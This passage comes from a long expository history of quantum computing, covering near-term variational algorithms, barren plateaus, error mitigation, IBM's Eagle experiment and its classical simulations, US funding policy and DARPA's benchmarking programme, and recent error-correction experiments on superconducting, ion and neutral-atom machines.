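He was just as careful about possible uses. He thought physicists could use 100 noisy qubits to study how entanglement spreads, which ordinary computers are especially bad at calculating. Accurate simulations of large molecules would probably have to wait for error correction. In machine learning, a million numbers fit into the amplitudes of 20 qubits, but loading them can take long enough to cancel the gain, and a measurement returns at most 20 bits. One of his more hopeful examples was the quantum algorithm for recommending products, but before the paper was published he added a note saying that Tang had matched it with a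 classical algorithm.

Preskill argued that the machines were worth building anyway because people often discover useful methods by trying them. The simplex method, a standard way to plan schedules and supplies, worked well in practice long before theorists could explain why. He expected the same of some quantum algorithms. But he thought the machines' main purpose was to prepare for better ones, and that "we must not lose sight of the essential longer-term goal" of fault tolerance.

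In 2004 the Army office and ARDA had told theorists to assume a fully working quantum computer. People designing for NISQ instead assumed a noisy one with about 100 qubits and fewer than 100 layers of gates. Theorists, experimenters and companies could work on the same kind of machine and try out their ideas within months. The two best-known algorithms, from 2013 and 2014, predate the name, but the name gave the work a common goal. Preskill wrote in *Quantum computing 40 years later* (2021) that the word had "caught on", though the machines were "not very useful yet".

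### A short circuit in a loop

Knowing the lowest energy of a molecule's electrons helps chemists predict how the molecule will react. The standard quantum method, phase estimation, needs one long calculation without decoherence. *A variational eigenvalue solver on a quantum processor* (2013) replaced that calculation with many short ones, on a small photonic processor connected to an ordinary computer. The method works because no state has an average energy below the lowest energy, so a lower average is always closer to the answer.

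The variational eigensolver works in a loop:

1. The ordinary computer writes the energy as a weighted sum of quantities that the quantum processor can measure.
2. The quantum processor prepares a state with a short circuit whose gates have adjustable angles.
3. It measures the state, and repeats the preparation and measurement many times to find the average of each quantity.
4. The ordinary computer adds up the averages and chooses new angles that should lower the total.
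5. The two machines repeat steps 2 to 4 until the energy stops falling.

Suppose the energy of a single qubit is Z + X, where Z is +1 if a measurement gives 0 and −1 if it gives 1, and X is defined the same way but measured after a Hadamard gate. For amplitudes (a, b), Z averages a² − b² and X averages 2ab. A qubit in state 1, or (0, 1), has an energy of −1. Turning it slightly to (0.09, 1.00) raises the energy to about −0.8, while turning it the other way, to (−0.09, 1.00), lowers it to about −1.2. The computer therefore keeps turning the qubit the second way until it reaches (−0.38, 0.92), where the energy is at its minimum of −1.41.

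Keeping the circuits short requires many runs, since making an average ten times more accurate takes 100 times as many. But the loop suits almost any hardware. According to *Photonic variational quantum eigensolver for NISQ-compatible quantum technology* (2025), groups have run it on photons, trapped ions, neutral atoms, quantum dots and superconducting circuits.

In *A Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm*, Farhi, Goldstone and Gutmann (2014) designed a short quantum circuit, known as QAOA, for problems like seating guests at two tables. QAOA starts with an equal superposition of all arrangements and alternates two operations. The first rotates the amplitude of each arrangement by an angle that depends on how many pairs of guests the arrangement suits, which doesn't change any probabilities. The second rotates every qubit partway towards a flip, so that the amplitudes of different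 arrangements interfere.

With two guests who dislike each other, the good arrangements are 01 and 10, which seat them apart. Every amplitude starts at 1/2. The first operation rotates the amplitudes of the good arrangements by a quarter turn. The second rotates each qubit by an eighth of a turn (half a turn would flip it). The routes from 00 and 11 then contribute 0.35 to the final amplitude of 00, and the routes from 01 and 10 contribute −0.35. These cancel, and the same happens for 11, so a measurement always gives 01 or 10.

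With more guests, the circuit repeats both operations p times, and an ordinary computer usually adjusts the 2p angles in a loop like the eigensolver's. A larger p gives better answers but makes the circuit longer, which adds errors. Farhi and colleagues studied the task of splitting a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. They proved that when every point has three links, QAOA with p = 1 achieves at least 0.6924 times the maximum number.

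A classical algorithm from 1995 guarantees about 0.878 of the maximum cut for any network. In *Quantum Supremacy through the Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm* (2016), Farhi and Harrow acknowledged that classical algorithms had better guarantees than the shortest version of QAOA, but argued that an ordinary computer couldn't efficiently imitate its output. That makes QAOA a candidate for a supremacy experiment, but it doesn't show that QAOA's answers are good.

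### Flat landscapes

The loop works only if a small change in the angles makes a measurable difference. *Barren plateaus in quantum neural network training landscapes* (McClean, Boixo and colleagues, 2018) showed that it usually doesn't when the starting angles are random, which was a popular choice. A long random circuit on n qubits spreads the state over all 2ⁿ bit strings, so almost any choice of angles gives nearly the same averages. The chance of finding a slope steep enough to measure falls exponentially with the number of qubits.

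For 50 qubits, the typical difference is roughly 1/√(2⁵⁰), or 3 in 100 million. Detecting it takes about 10¹⁵ runs, or about 18,000 years at 2,000 runs per second. Reaching one of these flat regions also doesn't mean the optimization has finished, because they need not be near a minimum, as *Layerwise learning for quantum neural networks* (2020) points out.

Short circuits can have the same problem if the score depends on all the qubits at once. Suppose each of 50 qubits has its own angle and the goal is to set them all to 0. If the score is the probability of reading 50 zeros, random angles succeed about once in 10¹⁵ runs, which is too rare to guide any adjustment. If the score is the number of zeros, a few thousand runs are enough to measure the effect of changing one qubit's angle. *Cost function dependent barren plateaus in shallow parametrized quantum circuits* proves that this difference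 holds for a broad family of short circuits.

The choice of score and circuit matters a great deal, but a better optimizer doesn't help, because the landscape stays flat. *Research progress on quantum neural networks and quantum machine learning* (2026) still describes barren plateaus as a major obstacle.

### Paying for noise with repetition

Error mitigation uses many noisy runs to estimate the average a perfect machine would have given, without repairing the qubits during the calculation as error correction does. In zero-noise extrapolation, the experimenter deliberately adds noise, measures how the average changes, and extrapolates back to zero noise. Suppose the true average is 0.80, the machine's own noise reduces it to 0.40, and 1.6 times as much noise reduces it to 0.26. A straight line through the two measured values gives 0.63 at zero noise, while an exponential curve gives 0.80.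 On a hard problem, nobody knows in advance which curve is right.

The number of runs is a bigger problem. If every gate has a 0.1% chance of destroying the signal, the signal shrinks exponentially as the circuit grows, but the random error in the average doesn't shrink with it. Compensating for this takes about 7 times as many runs for 1,000 gates, 22,000 times as many for 5,000, and nearly 500 million times as many for 10,000.

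In *Exponentially tighter bounds on limitations of quantum error mitigation*, Quek, Stilck França and colleagues (2024) proved that, for a large class of mitigation methods, the number of runs needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of qubits multiplied by the number of layers, even when the noise is known exactly. Earlier results had shown exponential growth only with the number of layers, which matters less for short circuits.

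Mitigation is hardest for circuits that entangle their qubits very quickly, because nearly every gate can affect the measured result. It takes fewer runs when only a few gates can affect the result, but such circuits are often easier to simulate classically too, a trade-off Preskill had warned about.

### IBM's 127 qubits

The best-known test of error mitigation was published on 14 June 2023. In *Evidence for the utility of quantum computing before fault tolerance*, Kim, Eddins and colleagues (2023) used IBM's 127-qubit Eagle processor to simulate a grid of tiny magnets. Each step rotated every qubit by the same angle and then made neighbouring qubits interact. Their longest circuit had 20 steps, with 2,880 controlled-NOT gates arranged in 60 layers. Even if each gate had an error rate of only 0.1%, all 2,880 would work in only about one run in 18.

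Kim and colleagues wanted averages, so they didn't need a perfect run. They measured at the normal noise level and at up to 1.6 times that level, then extrapolated to zero noise. They chose this method mainly because it needs relatively few runs, according to *Quantum Advantage* (2026), though one demonstration still took 384,000.

For circuits of five steps, the corrected averages closely followed exact calculations. For some longer circuits, Kim and colleagues could check the answer only at special angles, where every gate is a Clifford gate. In one such test, the processor gave the right answer and their classical approximation failed badly. They called this evidence of utility, but said they weren't solving a problem with a proven quantum speed-up. They also thought better classical methods might do well.

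Two such methods appeared within about two weeks. IBM's classical programs were tensor networks, which store a small table for each qubit and limit how much entanglement the links between tables can describe. IBM's main version arranged the qubits in a line, so neighbours on the chip could be far apart in the line. Tindall, Fishman and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient tensor network simulation of IBM's Eagle kicked Ising experiment*, gave their network the same links as the chip. They also treated it as if it had no loops, which worked well because the loops on the chip are long. For the five-step circuits, their method took less than four minutes on a laptop and gave far more accurate results than the processor.

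Begušić and Chan (2023), in *Fast classical simulation of evidence for the utility of quantum computing*, followed the measured quantity backwards through the circuit instead. A Clifford gate turns it into one other simple quantity, but other gates can split it into two, so the list could double at every gate. Begušić and Chan kept the list short by dropping terms that usually contribute little. The times for one angle in the 20-step experiment were as follows:

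| Method | Time |
| --- | --- |
| IBM's tensor network, on 64 processor cores | 30 hours |
| Eagle, as IBM ran it | 9.5 hours |
| Eagle, without delays from classical processing (estimate) | 5 minutes |
| Begušić and Chan, on one laptop core | 1 to 2 minutes |

By September, *Efficient tensor network simulation of IBM's largest quantum processors* (Patra, 2023) had extended the simulation to the layouts of IBM's 433-qubit and 1,121-qubit chips. However, nobody has exact answers for the 20-step circuit at most angles, and Tindall and colleagues found that at some angles the classical methods gave results that differed from each other as well as from Eagle's. Begušić and Chan wrote that they still had to study how their results changed as they kept more terms.

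As with Sycamore, the machine had worked well, but the first classical comparison was too weak. *A polynomial-time classical algorithm for noisy quantum circuits* (2024) offers strong evidence that ordinary computers can efficiently simulate noisy circuits that lack error correction, which is a more general reason to doubt that larger noisy machines will outperform them. A polynomial running time can still be impractically long if the noise is low, so this doesn't rule out a useful advantage for a particular machine.

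### Did it slow down fault tolerance?

The clearest figures on how many people worked in quantum information cover the whole field. Membership of the American Physical Society's quantum information division grew from 929 in 2009 to 1,831 in 2017 and 3,539 in 2023, or about 9% a year before Preskill's talk and 12% a year afterwards. These figures don't show how many members worked on near-term algorithms, or what they would have done otherwise. Answering that would require a count of papers, grants or jobs that separated near-term work from work on fault tolerance.

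The turn was arguably a distraction. Kim and colleagues write that "substantial research effort" had gone into algorithms for noisy machines, and none of these algorithms had beaten the best classical methods at anything commercially useful. Error mitigation is also a poor long-term substitute for error correction, because its overhead generally grows exponentially, while the overhead of correction grows only slowly.

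But the prospect of early uses also gave companies a reason to invest, build machines with 100 qubits and let outsiders use them over the internet. Preskill had pointed out that better gates allow longer circuits now and will reduce the number of physical qubits that each logical qubit needs later. Work on long-term theory also continued. Gidney and Ekerå published their estimate for breaking RSA in 2019, and Ryan Babbush, who had helped discover barren plateaus, later worked on the estimate for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography.

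The turn to near-term machines probably did little to slow hardware progress toward fault tolerance, because most improvements to qubits help both kinds of machine. It may have slowed theory more, because students who spent years tuning variational circuits were not designing error-correcting codes. But some of the near-term theory will last, including the proofs about barren plateaus and error mitigation, which people might not have looked for without machines to apply them to.

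In *Beyond NISQ* (2025), Preskill wrote that nobody had demonstrated a commercially valuable advantage with a noisy machine, and that he saw no persuasive theoretical reason to expect one without error correction. He proposed a "megaquop" machine as the next goal. It would run about a million operations, for instance 10,000 layers on 100 logical qubits. He guessed that tens of thousands of good physical qubits might be enough, but said he could not promise that the machine would have commercial uses.

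By December 2025 Preskill was more positive about the machines' scientific uses. In *Quantum computing in the second quantum century*, a talk to the same annual conference, he said that a few years earlier he had not been "particularly excited" about running applications on the available machines, but was now more interested. His examples included simulations of electrons on a 6 × 6 grid that used more than 4,000 two-qubit gates, about four times the rough limit he gave in 2018. Classical approximations gave somewhat different answers, and one of the teams argued that the quantum results were more trustworthy. Preskill still saw only "limited commercial value" in such machines, and thought that a wide range of uses would require billions or trillions of gates, and therefore error correction.

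## Companies and the National Quantum Initiative, 2014–2026

By 2025, companies owned nearly all the machines Preskill was assessing. Ten years earlier, most of the best qubits had been in university laboratories that depended on federal grants. In April 2014, John Martinis's group at Santa Barbara reported a chip with five superconducting qubits, whose two-qubit gates worked up to 99.4% of the time, about the accuracy at which the surface code starts to reduce errors. IARPA had paid for the work through the Army Research Office. That September, Google hired Martinis and much of his group, who stayed in Santa Barbara and built Sycamore there.

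IBM already had a laboratory and recruited from the Yale group that had designed the transmon. Jay Gambetta, now the director of IBM Research, had been a postdoc at Yale, and his colleague Jerry Chow earned his doctorate there. IARPA also supported IBM's work. In May 2016 IBM put a five-qubit machine online for anyone to use for free. A student without a laboratory could now run a circuit on real hardware and see how noise affected it, although users gained no computing power because a laptop can easily simulate five qubits. By IBM's count, more than 340 organizations use its quantum computers today.

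### From the Boulder trap to the stock exchange

One can trace the trapped-ion companies back to the 1995 gate almost person by person. Christopher Monroe, who worked on that gate with Navy and Army money, published a new design with David Kielpinski and David Wineland in 2002 that addressed a weakness of the Cirac–Zoller plan. A long row of ions can vibrate in many ways at similar frequencies, so the laser has to act slowly to excite only the intended vibration.

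Kielpinski, Monroe and Wineland proposed keeping the ions in many small zones on one chip. To run a gate, the computer changes the voltages on nearby electrodes to move two ions into the same zone, then separates them. Moving ions heats them, and the heat causes errors in later gates. A laser therefore cools a second kind of ion in the same zone, and that ion cools its neighbours without disturbing their qubits. The design is called a quantum charge-coupled device, after the camera chips that pass electric charge from cell to cell.

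Honeywell, which had made trap chips for an IARPA project, built a computer on this plan and offered it to customers in 2020. A year later it merged the business with a British software company to form Quantinuum, whose shares now trade on Nasdaq.

Monroe had meanwhile moved to the University of Maryland. He and Jungsang Kim of Duke University worked on another IARPA project, to connect separate ion traps with photons. In 2015 they founded IonQ with $2 million of venture capital and licences from their universities. Amazon began selling time on IonQ's machine in 2020, 25 years after the Boulder gate. Public money had paid for most of the work in the first 20 of those years. Not all of IonQ's present technology comes from US grants. In 2025 the company paid about $1.1 billion for Oxford Ionics, a spin-off from the University of Oxford. Chris Ballance, one of the founders of Oxford Ionics,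 now runs IonQ's quantum computing business.

### Microsoft's missing particle

Microsoft chose a qubit that nobody had yet made. In 2005 it set up a group in Santa Barbara under the mathematician Michael Freedman to build a computer from anyons, as Kitaev had suggested. The group settled on thin semiconductor wires touching a superconductor. Theory predicts that, in the right magnetic field, an electron state in such a wire can split into two halves, called Majorana modes, one at each end. The wire stores information in whether that state is full or empty, and a disturbance at only one end can neither read nor change it. Two such wires are enough for a qubit.

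In 2018 a Microsoft-supported group in Delft reported in *Nature* that a wire's conductance had settled at exactly the value predicted for a Majorana mode. The physicists Sergey Frolov and Vincent Mourik then obtained the unpublished data and found measurements that didn't fit the claim. The Delft group retracted the paper in 2021. A panel of outside experts found no intent to deceive and thought the researchers had gotten carried away by excitement.

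Microsoft announced a chip with topological qubits, Majorana 1, in February 2025. The accompanying *Nature* paper showed that a device could detect whether a wire held an even or odd number of electrons, a measurement that a topological quantum computer would need. But the journal's editors noted in the published review file that this was not evidence of Majorana modes. Henry Legg, a physicist at St Andrews, also criticized Microsoft's test for identifying topological devices, because he found that its result could change with the range of measurements used. Microsoft defended the test and said it had newer data.

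In the same month, DARPA announced that Microsoft had entered the last phase of the agency's programme for evaluating quantum computers. This is some evidence in Microsoft's favour, because DARPA's reviewers can see confidential results, but outside physicists can't check the reviewers' judgement without seeing the same data.

### The Act of 2018

The National Quantum Initiative Act began with people who stood to benefit from it. In 2017 the National Photonics Initiative, a coalition of optics societies and companies, called for a national programme, and Monroe and Michael Raymer of the University of Oregon did much of the drafting. Monroe testified before the House Science Committee that October, when he was both a professor and a founder of IonQ. The committee's Republican chairman, Lamar Smith, and its senior Democrat, Eddie Bernice Johnson, introduced the bill the following June. The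 House approved the final text by 348 votes to 11, and President Trump signed it on 21 December 2018.

The National Quantum Initiative Act passed easily because it regulated no company and would send money to universities and national laboratories in many states. The vote also fits Glickman's account of competition between countries. China had launched a quantum communications satellite in 2016 and was building a large national laboratory in Hefei, and the European Union had planned a €1 billion programme.

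| Agency | Authorized for 2019–2023 | Main purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIST | $400 million | Research, measurement and a consortium with industry |
| National Science Foundation | $250 million | Two to five university centres |
| Department of Energy | $625 million | Two to five larger research centres |

The Act also created a coordination office in the White House. The Department of Energy opened five centres in 2020, led by its laboratories at Argonne, Berkeley, Brookhaven, Fermilab and Oak Ridge. The NSF set up five university institutes in 2020 and 2021, at about $25 million each.

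The Act authorized $1.275 billion over five years, but Congress has to approve the actual funding separately each year. By the White House's count, federal spending on quantum research rose from $449 million in fiscal 2019 to $672 million in 2020, $855 million in 2021 and $1.03 billion in 2022. The total for those four years was about $3 billion, more than twice what the Act authorized for five. But the count includes defence research outside the Act and projects that began before it, so the difference doesn't measure what the Act achieved.

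### A law that lapsed and money that continued

The Act's authorizations ran out in September 2023. Its framework still exists, although Nextgov's *Senate committee approves quantum reauthorization bill with 7 amendments* (2026) describes the whole Act as expired. The bill now in the Senate would extend the initiative by five years, from 2029 to December 2034, according to Clarksville Online's *Tennessee’s Marsha Blackburn Joins Colleagues to Reauthorize National Quantum Initiative* (2026).

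Two earlier attempts to reauthorize the National Quantum Initiative failed. A House committee unanimously approved a bill in 2023, but it stalled, and a 2024 Senate bill never left committee. A bill that senators introduced in January 2026 would give NIST $85 million a year and NASA $25 million, as FedScoop's *Quantum initiative reauthorization gets reboot in Senate* reports. It specifies no amount for the NSF, although it would require the agency to create new centres and testbeds. The Senate Commerce Committee approved this bill in April. On 29 April the House Science Committee sent a different bill to the full House by voice vote.

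Neither had become law by 25 September, when Brad Blakestad, who heads the White House coordination office, said he hoped a bill would eventually reach the president (MeriTalk's *Agencies Draft New Quantum Sensing, Networking Plans*). Federal support has continued despite the delay. In November 2025 the Department of Energy renewed its five centres with another $625 million, without a new authorization. In June 2026 Trump set goals by executive order instead, including a quantum computer capable of advanced scientific research by 2028.

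### The complaint about hype

Some of the sharpest complaints came from inside the field. Sankar Das Sarma of the University of Maryland, who had helped propose the kind of wire that Microsoft uses, wrote in 2022 that quantum computing had a hype problem. He supported the research but objected to promises of early profits. Nikita Gourianov, a physicist at Oxford, went further that year, calling the industry a bubble and saying it earned little from solving customers' problems.

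Torsten Hoefler, Thomas Häner and Matthias Troyer made a more technical case in 2023, arguing that a quadratic speedup, such as that of Grover's search, is too small to be useful in practice because error-corrected quantum gates will be far slower than ordinary chips. Troyer had by then moved from Zurich to Microsoft, so he had no obvious reason to understate the industry's prospects.

Suppose a quantum computer can test 1,000 candidates a second and an ordinary processor a trillion. For a search among 10¹⁸ candidates, the quantum computer needs about 10⁹ tests and the processor 10¹⁸, so both take about 12 days. The quantum computer is faster only on longer searches. Compared with 100 such processors, it is faster only on searches that take it more than three years. Most of the business uses in company brochures, such as scheduling and searching databases, offer no more than this kind of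 speedup. Hoefler, Häner and Troyer thought that simulating chemistry and materials was much more promising, because the gain there may be exponential and the input is small.

Investors also seem to have been guessing, judging by share prices. In January 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that very useful quantum computers were perhaps 20 years away, and IonQ lost about 40% of its value in a day. D-Wave's chief executive replied that customers were already using his company's machines, and Huang took back his remark in March. IonQ's 2024 revenue was $43 million, so its value of several billion dollars depended almost entirely on what investors expected of later machines.

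The companies' best reply is that they have published dates anyone can check. IBM, for instance, expects to deliver its first fault-tolerant system in 2029, though customers will still have to find a use for it that is worth the price.

### A machine worth more than it costs

DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, which started in July 2024, addresses this point directly. Its question is whether any approach can produce a machine by 2033 whose computations are worth more than the machine costs. Sycamore's random strings would count for nothing here, however long a supercomputer took to imitate them. The companies go through three stages, and DARPA listed these as active on 8 October 2026:

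| Stage | The company's task | Maximum award | Active companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Describe a plausible machine | $1 million | Google, Quandela |
| B | Plan the research, the prototypes and how to reduce the risks | $15 million | Nord Quantique, Photonic, Quantinuum, Quantum Motion, QuEra, Silicon Quantum Computing, Xanadu |
| C | Show government testers that the machine can be built and will work | $300 million | Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM, IonQ, Microsoft, PsiQuantum |

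The table does not rank the companies. Google is in Stage A partly because it joined only in September 2025, whereas Microsoft and PsiQuantum came through a pilot programme, according to DARPA's *Stage B Selection*. A company also disappears from the list while it waits for its next contract. Rejected companies can return. Atom Computing failed to get past the first phase of the pilot but is now in Stage C.

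Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ entered Stage C on 7 October with about $200 million in new funding between them (Frudd, 2026, *Pentagon Unveils $350 Million In Quantum Computing Initiatives*). The average of $50 million per company is far below the maximum. IonQ says its agreement could be worth $300 million and runs through 2029, but most of the money depends on future decisions by Congress and DARPA.

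IonQ called its promotion "a significant vote of confidence", which is fair with respect to its plan, but the hardware tests are only now beginning. Even a company that completes Stage C won't necessarily have a useful machine. DARPA (2025) told applicants that the goal was to agree that the company was ready to finalize its design and start manufacturing.

DARPA has nevertheless grown more optimistic. It now thinks it more likely than not that at least one company will succeed by 2033, because different technologies face different obstacles. This reasoning holds if the obstacles are separate. If six companies each had an independent 15% chance, the chance of at least one success would be 62%. If there were also a 30% chance of a problem that would stop all of them, such as too few valuable uses, the figure would fall to 44%. DARPA hasn't published the calculation behind its estimate. It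 is also about to hold workshops to look for applications, so the risk of too few valuable uses remains.

### Shares for the government

On 21 May 2026, before DARPA had finished its checks, the Department of Commerce (2026) announced letters of intent to invest $2.013 billion in nine companies. The money would come through the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that mainly supports chip manufacturing, and the government would receive a minority, non-controlling stake in each company.

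| Company | Planned funding | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | $1 billion | A factory for superconducting quantum wafers |
| GlobalFoundries | $375 million | A factory for several kinds of quantum chip |
| Atom Computing, Infleqtion | $100 million each | Neutral atoms |
| D-Wave, Rigetti | $100 million each | Superconducting qubits, and annealing at D-Wave |
| PsiQuantum | $100 million | Photons |
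| Quantinuum | $100 million | Trapped ions |
| Diraq | $38 million | Silicon qubits |

On 8 September the department followed its non-binding letters of intent with final awards worth up to $775 million to GlobalFoundries, D-Wave, PsiQuantum, Quantinuum and Rigetti (Hsiao (2026), *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached*). It signed Atom Computing's award on 13 November. D-Wave, Rigetti and Quantinuum each gave the government shares worth the full $100 million award at signing, but they receive about half the cash only when they meet milestones (Ivezic (2026), *CHIPS Act Quantum Equity*). Until then, the government holds shares worth roughly twice what it has paid, at the signing-day price.

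The department says the stakes will improve the return to taxpayers. There is a reasonable case for this, because public grants paid for much of the early work behind these companies, and private shareholders would otherwise collect most of the profit. But one part of the government now gains when quantum shares rise, while another part, DARPA, publishes judgements that can move them. PsiQuantum is in Stage C, has a $100 million award from Commerce, and has been offered a Pentagon loan of about $150 million. If DARPA's testers found a fatal flaw in its design, they would be reporting a loss for the Commerce Department and, if the loan had gone ahead, for the Pentagon, which DARPA is part of.

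The two programmes also seem to choose differently. Three of the seven computer makers that Commerce picked for its portfolio in May (D-Wave, Infleqtion and Rigetti) were not on DARPA's October list. They may never have applied, or may have been between contracts. But Commerce's statement gave only a purpose for each award, with no test results or comparison between the companies. The awards' milestones may be as strict as those in the Army's 2004 grants, but the announcement didn't include them.

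## Error correction on real machines, 2021–2026

A quantum computer worth more than it costs will almost certainly need error correction, so the companies' prospects depend on whether the theory of the 1990s works on real hardware. According to the threshold theorem, a larger code should make a logical qubit more reliable if the physical error rate is low enough. Experimenters can test this prediction, but before 2024 no quantum processor had clearly passed the test.

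### A patch of qubits

The surface code, the flat version of Kitaev's toric code, stores one logical qubit in a square patch of d × d data qubits with d² − 1 measuring qubits between them. The total is 17 qubits for d = 3, 49 for d = 5 and 97 for d = 7. Each measuring qubit interacts with the four data qubits around it, or two at the edge. Half of the measuring qubits check their neighbours for bit flips and the other half for phase errors. The machine repeats every check in every cycle because a check can go wrong.

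A program called the decoder looks for checks whose results have changed since the previous cycle. A flipped data qubit changes the results of the checks next to it, and they stay changed, while a misread check usually changes back in the next cycle. The decoder uses the whole pattern of changes to work out which errors were most likely.

The decoder can choose the wrong correction. Suppose the code distance d is 3 and two of the three data qubits in one row flip. The checks give the same results as if only the third had flipped. The decoder assumes the single flip because it is more likely, and flips the third qubit to correct it. All three qubits have now flipped, so every check passes even though the logical qubit has changed its value.

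The distance d is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the logical qubit without any check failing. A decoder can correct any (d − 1)/2 errors, so a logical error takes at least (d + 1)/2 of them, and its probability is roughly proportional to

(p/p_th)^((d + 1)/2)

where p is the physical error rate and p_th the threshold. Increasing d by 2 therefore divides the logical error rate by p_th/p, a ratio that physicists call Λ. Hardware with half the threshold error rate has a Λ of 2. Above the threshold, Λ is less than 1 and a larger patch is worse.

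The surface code suits superconducting chips, where a qubit can usually interact only with its neighbours. Restricting other schemes to neighbouring interactions lowered their thresholds to 10⁻⁵ or less, but the surface code's was about 0.75%, according to *Surface code quantum error correction incorporating accurate error propagation* (2010). In a 2021 experiment, Google used a line of qubits to suppress either bit flips or phase errors, but not both at once. The review *Quantum computing at the quantum advantage threshold* (2022) overstates this as the correction of arbitrary errors. It also describes a 17-qubit surface code as a proof of principle.

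### Google's test

*Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) reports Google's experiment on the 105-qubit Willow chip. The team ran nine patches with d = 3, four with d = 5 and one with d = 7, all on the same grid, for up to 250 cycles. The largest patch used four extra qubits to remove leakage, which happens when a qubit slips out of 0 and 1 into another state.

In a fit to all three sizes, the logical error rate fell by a factor of 2.14 at each step. At d = 7, the rate was 0.143% per cycle, and the fit implies about 0.31% at d = 5 and 0.65% at d = 3. The logical qubit lasted 291 microseconds on average, 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit in the patch, which lasted 119. Even so, after 250 cycles, or about 275 microseconds, the stored value would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

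The team decoded the d = 7 data afterwards. A working computer has to decode as it runs, because some later gates depend on the corrected results, and a decoder that falls behind builds up a backlog. On a 72-qubit chip, Google's real-time decoder kept up with a d = 5 patch for a million cycles of 1.1 microseconds each. Decoding at this speed was less accurate, with an error rate of 0.35% per cycle compared with 0.27% for a slower decoder on the same data.

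To look for rarer problems, the team ran a repetition code with d = 29 on the 72-qubit chip. Such a code protects against only bit flips or only phase errors, but does so far better than a surface code with the same number of qubits. In 20 billion cycles, the chip had six large bursts of errors, about one an hour. Each affected around 30 neighbouring qubits at once and faded within about a millisecond. Because of these bursts, the error rate stopped falling at about 10⁻¹⁰ per cycle, however large the code.

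Google did not know what caused the new error bursts. On an earlier chip, high-energy impacts had caused bursts every ten seconds or so, which kept the logical error rate from falling below about 10⁻⁶. The team attributed the improvement since then to redesigned junctions in the circuits. The new bursts may also have an engineering solution, but it has yet to be found.

Improving the qubits would help much more than adding more of them. The team calculated that reaching a logical error rate of 10⁻⁶ with Willow's qubits would take a distance-27 patch of 1,457 qubits. Halving the physical error rate would divide that patch's logical error rate by 2¹⁴, or about 16,000.

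### Ions and neutral atoms

Trapped ions have since produced much lower error rates. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) stored logical qubits on Quantinuum's 98-qubit Helios machine. They used colour codes, a family whose smallest member is Steane's seven-qubit code. Qubits in the barium ions can leak into six nearby energy levels, so the team used laser pulses to push leaked ions back. This reduced the logical error rate fourfold at d = 3 and eightfold at d = 5.

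| | Willow, 2024 | Helios, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code | Surface | Colour |
| Physical qubits at d = 7 | 101 | 73 |
| Λ | 2.14 | 12 |
| Logical error rate per cycle at d = 7 | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Physical qubits for an error rate of 10⁻¹², if the trend continued | About 7,900 | About 660 |

The last row is only an extrapolation, and Google's hourly bursts would stop Willow's trend well before 10⁻¹². The Helios figure for d = 7 comes from three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 cycles each, so the true rate could easily be twice as high. Google has meanwhile reduced its rate to 0.0772%, according to Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction*. Ion machines also have clocks orders of magnitude slower than those of superconducting machines, a disadvantage that error rates per cycle don't show.

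Neutral atoms also escape from their laser traps, a problem Atom Computing and Microsoft addressed in *Quantum error correction with the toric code* (2026). The atoms holding data and the atoms used for measurement kept swapping roles, so the machine soon measured and cooled every atom and replaced any it had lost. The team also loaded fresh atoms every ten cycles, and so kept Kitaev's original doughnut-shaped code running for up to 90 cycles.

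The benefit of a larger code was less clear. Over four to eight cycles, a code with 32 data atoms had fewer errors than one with 16, by a factor of about 1.3 at four cycles. In the longer runs, the two performed about equally well. Atom Computing's team warned that it couldn't rule out that errors per operation grow with the size of the machine. A Harvard-led group had earlier found that a d = 5 code performed better than a d = 3 code with neutral atoms, but it made all its measurements at the end.

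### From storing to computing

To compute, a machine needs gates between logical qubits as well as memory, and for Clifford gates the results are now good. Colour codes allow the same simple qubit-by-qubit gates as Steane's code. Lavasani and colleagues ran random two-qubit Clifford operations at d = 5 and measured about 7 errors in 100,000, compared with 95 on bare ions. They couldn't try d = 7 because two blocks of that size need more qubits than Helios has.

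Superconducting qubits can't move, so their logical gates usually rely on lattice surgery, which joins two patches of qubits by measuring checks along the border between them. Andreas Wallraff's group at ETH Zurich performed lattice surgery while correcting errors that arose during the operation, as SciTechDaily's *Physicists Perform “Quantum Surgery” To Fix Errors While Computing* (2026) reports.

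Clifford gates alone aren't enough for a quantum computer. The usual addition is the T gate, which rotates the amplitude of 1 by an eighth of a turn. As in Shor's method for the Toffoli gate, the machine prepares a state, called a "magic state", separately from the data and then uses it to apply the rotation.

Freshly made magic states are too noisy to use directly. In 2005 Sergey Bravyi and Kitaev showed how to distil many poor ones into a few good ones. One of their recipes turns 15 states with a 1% error rate into one with an error rate of about 0.0035%. The first distillation with logical qubits used neutral atoms, according to *A Three-Layer Architecture for Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computing* (2026). A newer method, cultivation, needs fewer qubits than distillation. It grows one magic state inside a small code and starts again if a check fails. Emma Rosenfeld and others at Google published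 a cultivation experiment in 2026.

The number of logical qubits is a poor guide to how well a machine protects them. QuEra's processor of 48 logical qubits only detected errors and discarded the affected runs, as *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) points out. Discarding works for short circuits, but in a long calculation almost every run will have an error. In July 2026 IBM (2026) announced a computation with 70 logical qubits and 2,415 two-qubit operations. Its encoding was also designed to detect errors, and the task was a form of random sampling with no practical use. But the computation included 468 T gates, and the encoding let the team estimate how accurate the samples were, whereas Google had to infer the accuracy of Sycamore's samples.

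### More logical qubits in a block

A surface-code patch of any size holds one logical qubit, partly because it is flat. Bravyi, David Poulin and Barbara Terhal proved that if every check on a flat grid involves only nearby qubits, the number of logical qubits times d² can't exceed a fixed multiple of the number of physical qubits.

Codes with long-range checks avoid this limit. In the most popular family, quantum low-density parity-check (qLDPC) codes, each check still involves only a few qubits, but those qubits can be far apart. One that IBM researchers published in 2024 holds 12 logical qubits at d = 12 in 288 physical qubits, including those used for the checks. Twelve surface-code patches with the same distance would need 3,444. But each qubit in the IBM code needs six connections, some of them long, which is difficult to build on a chip. Machines that use ions or neutral atoms can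 instead move their qubits next to each other.

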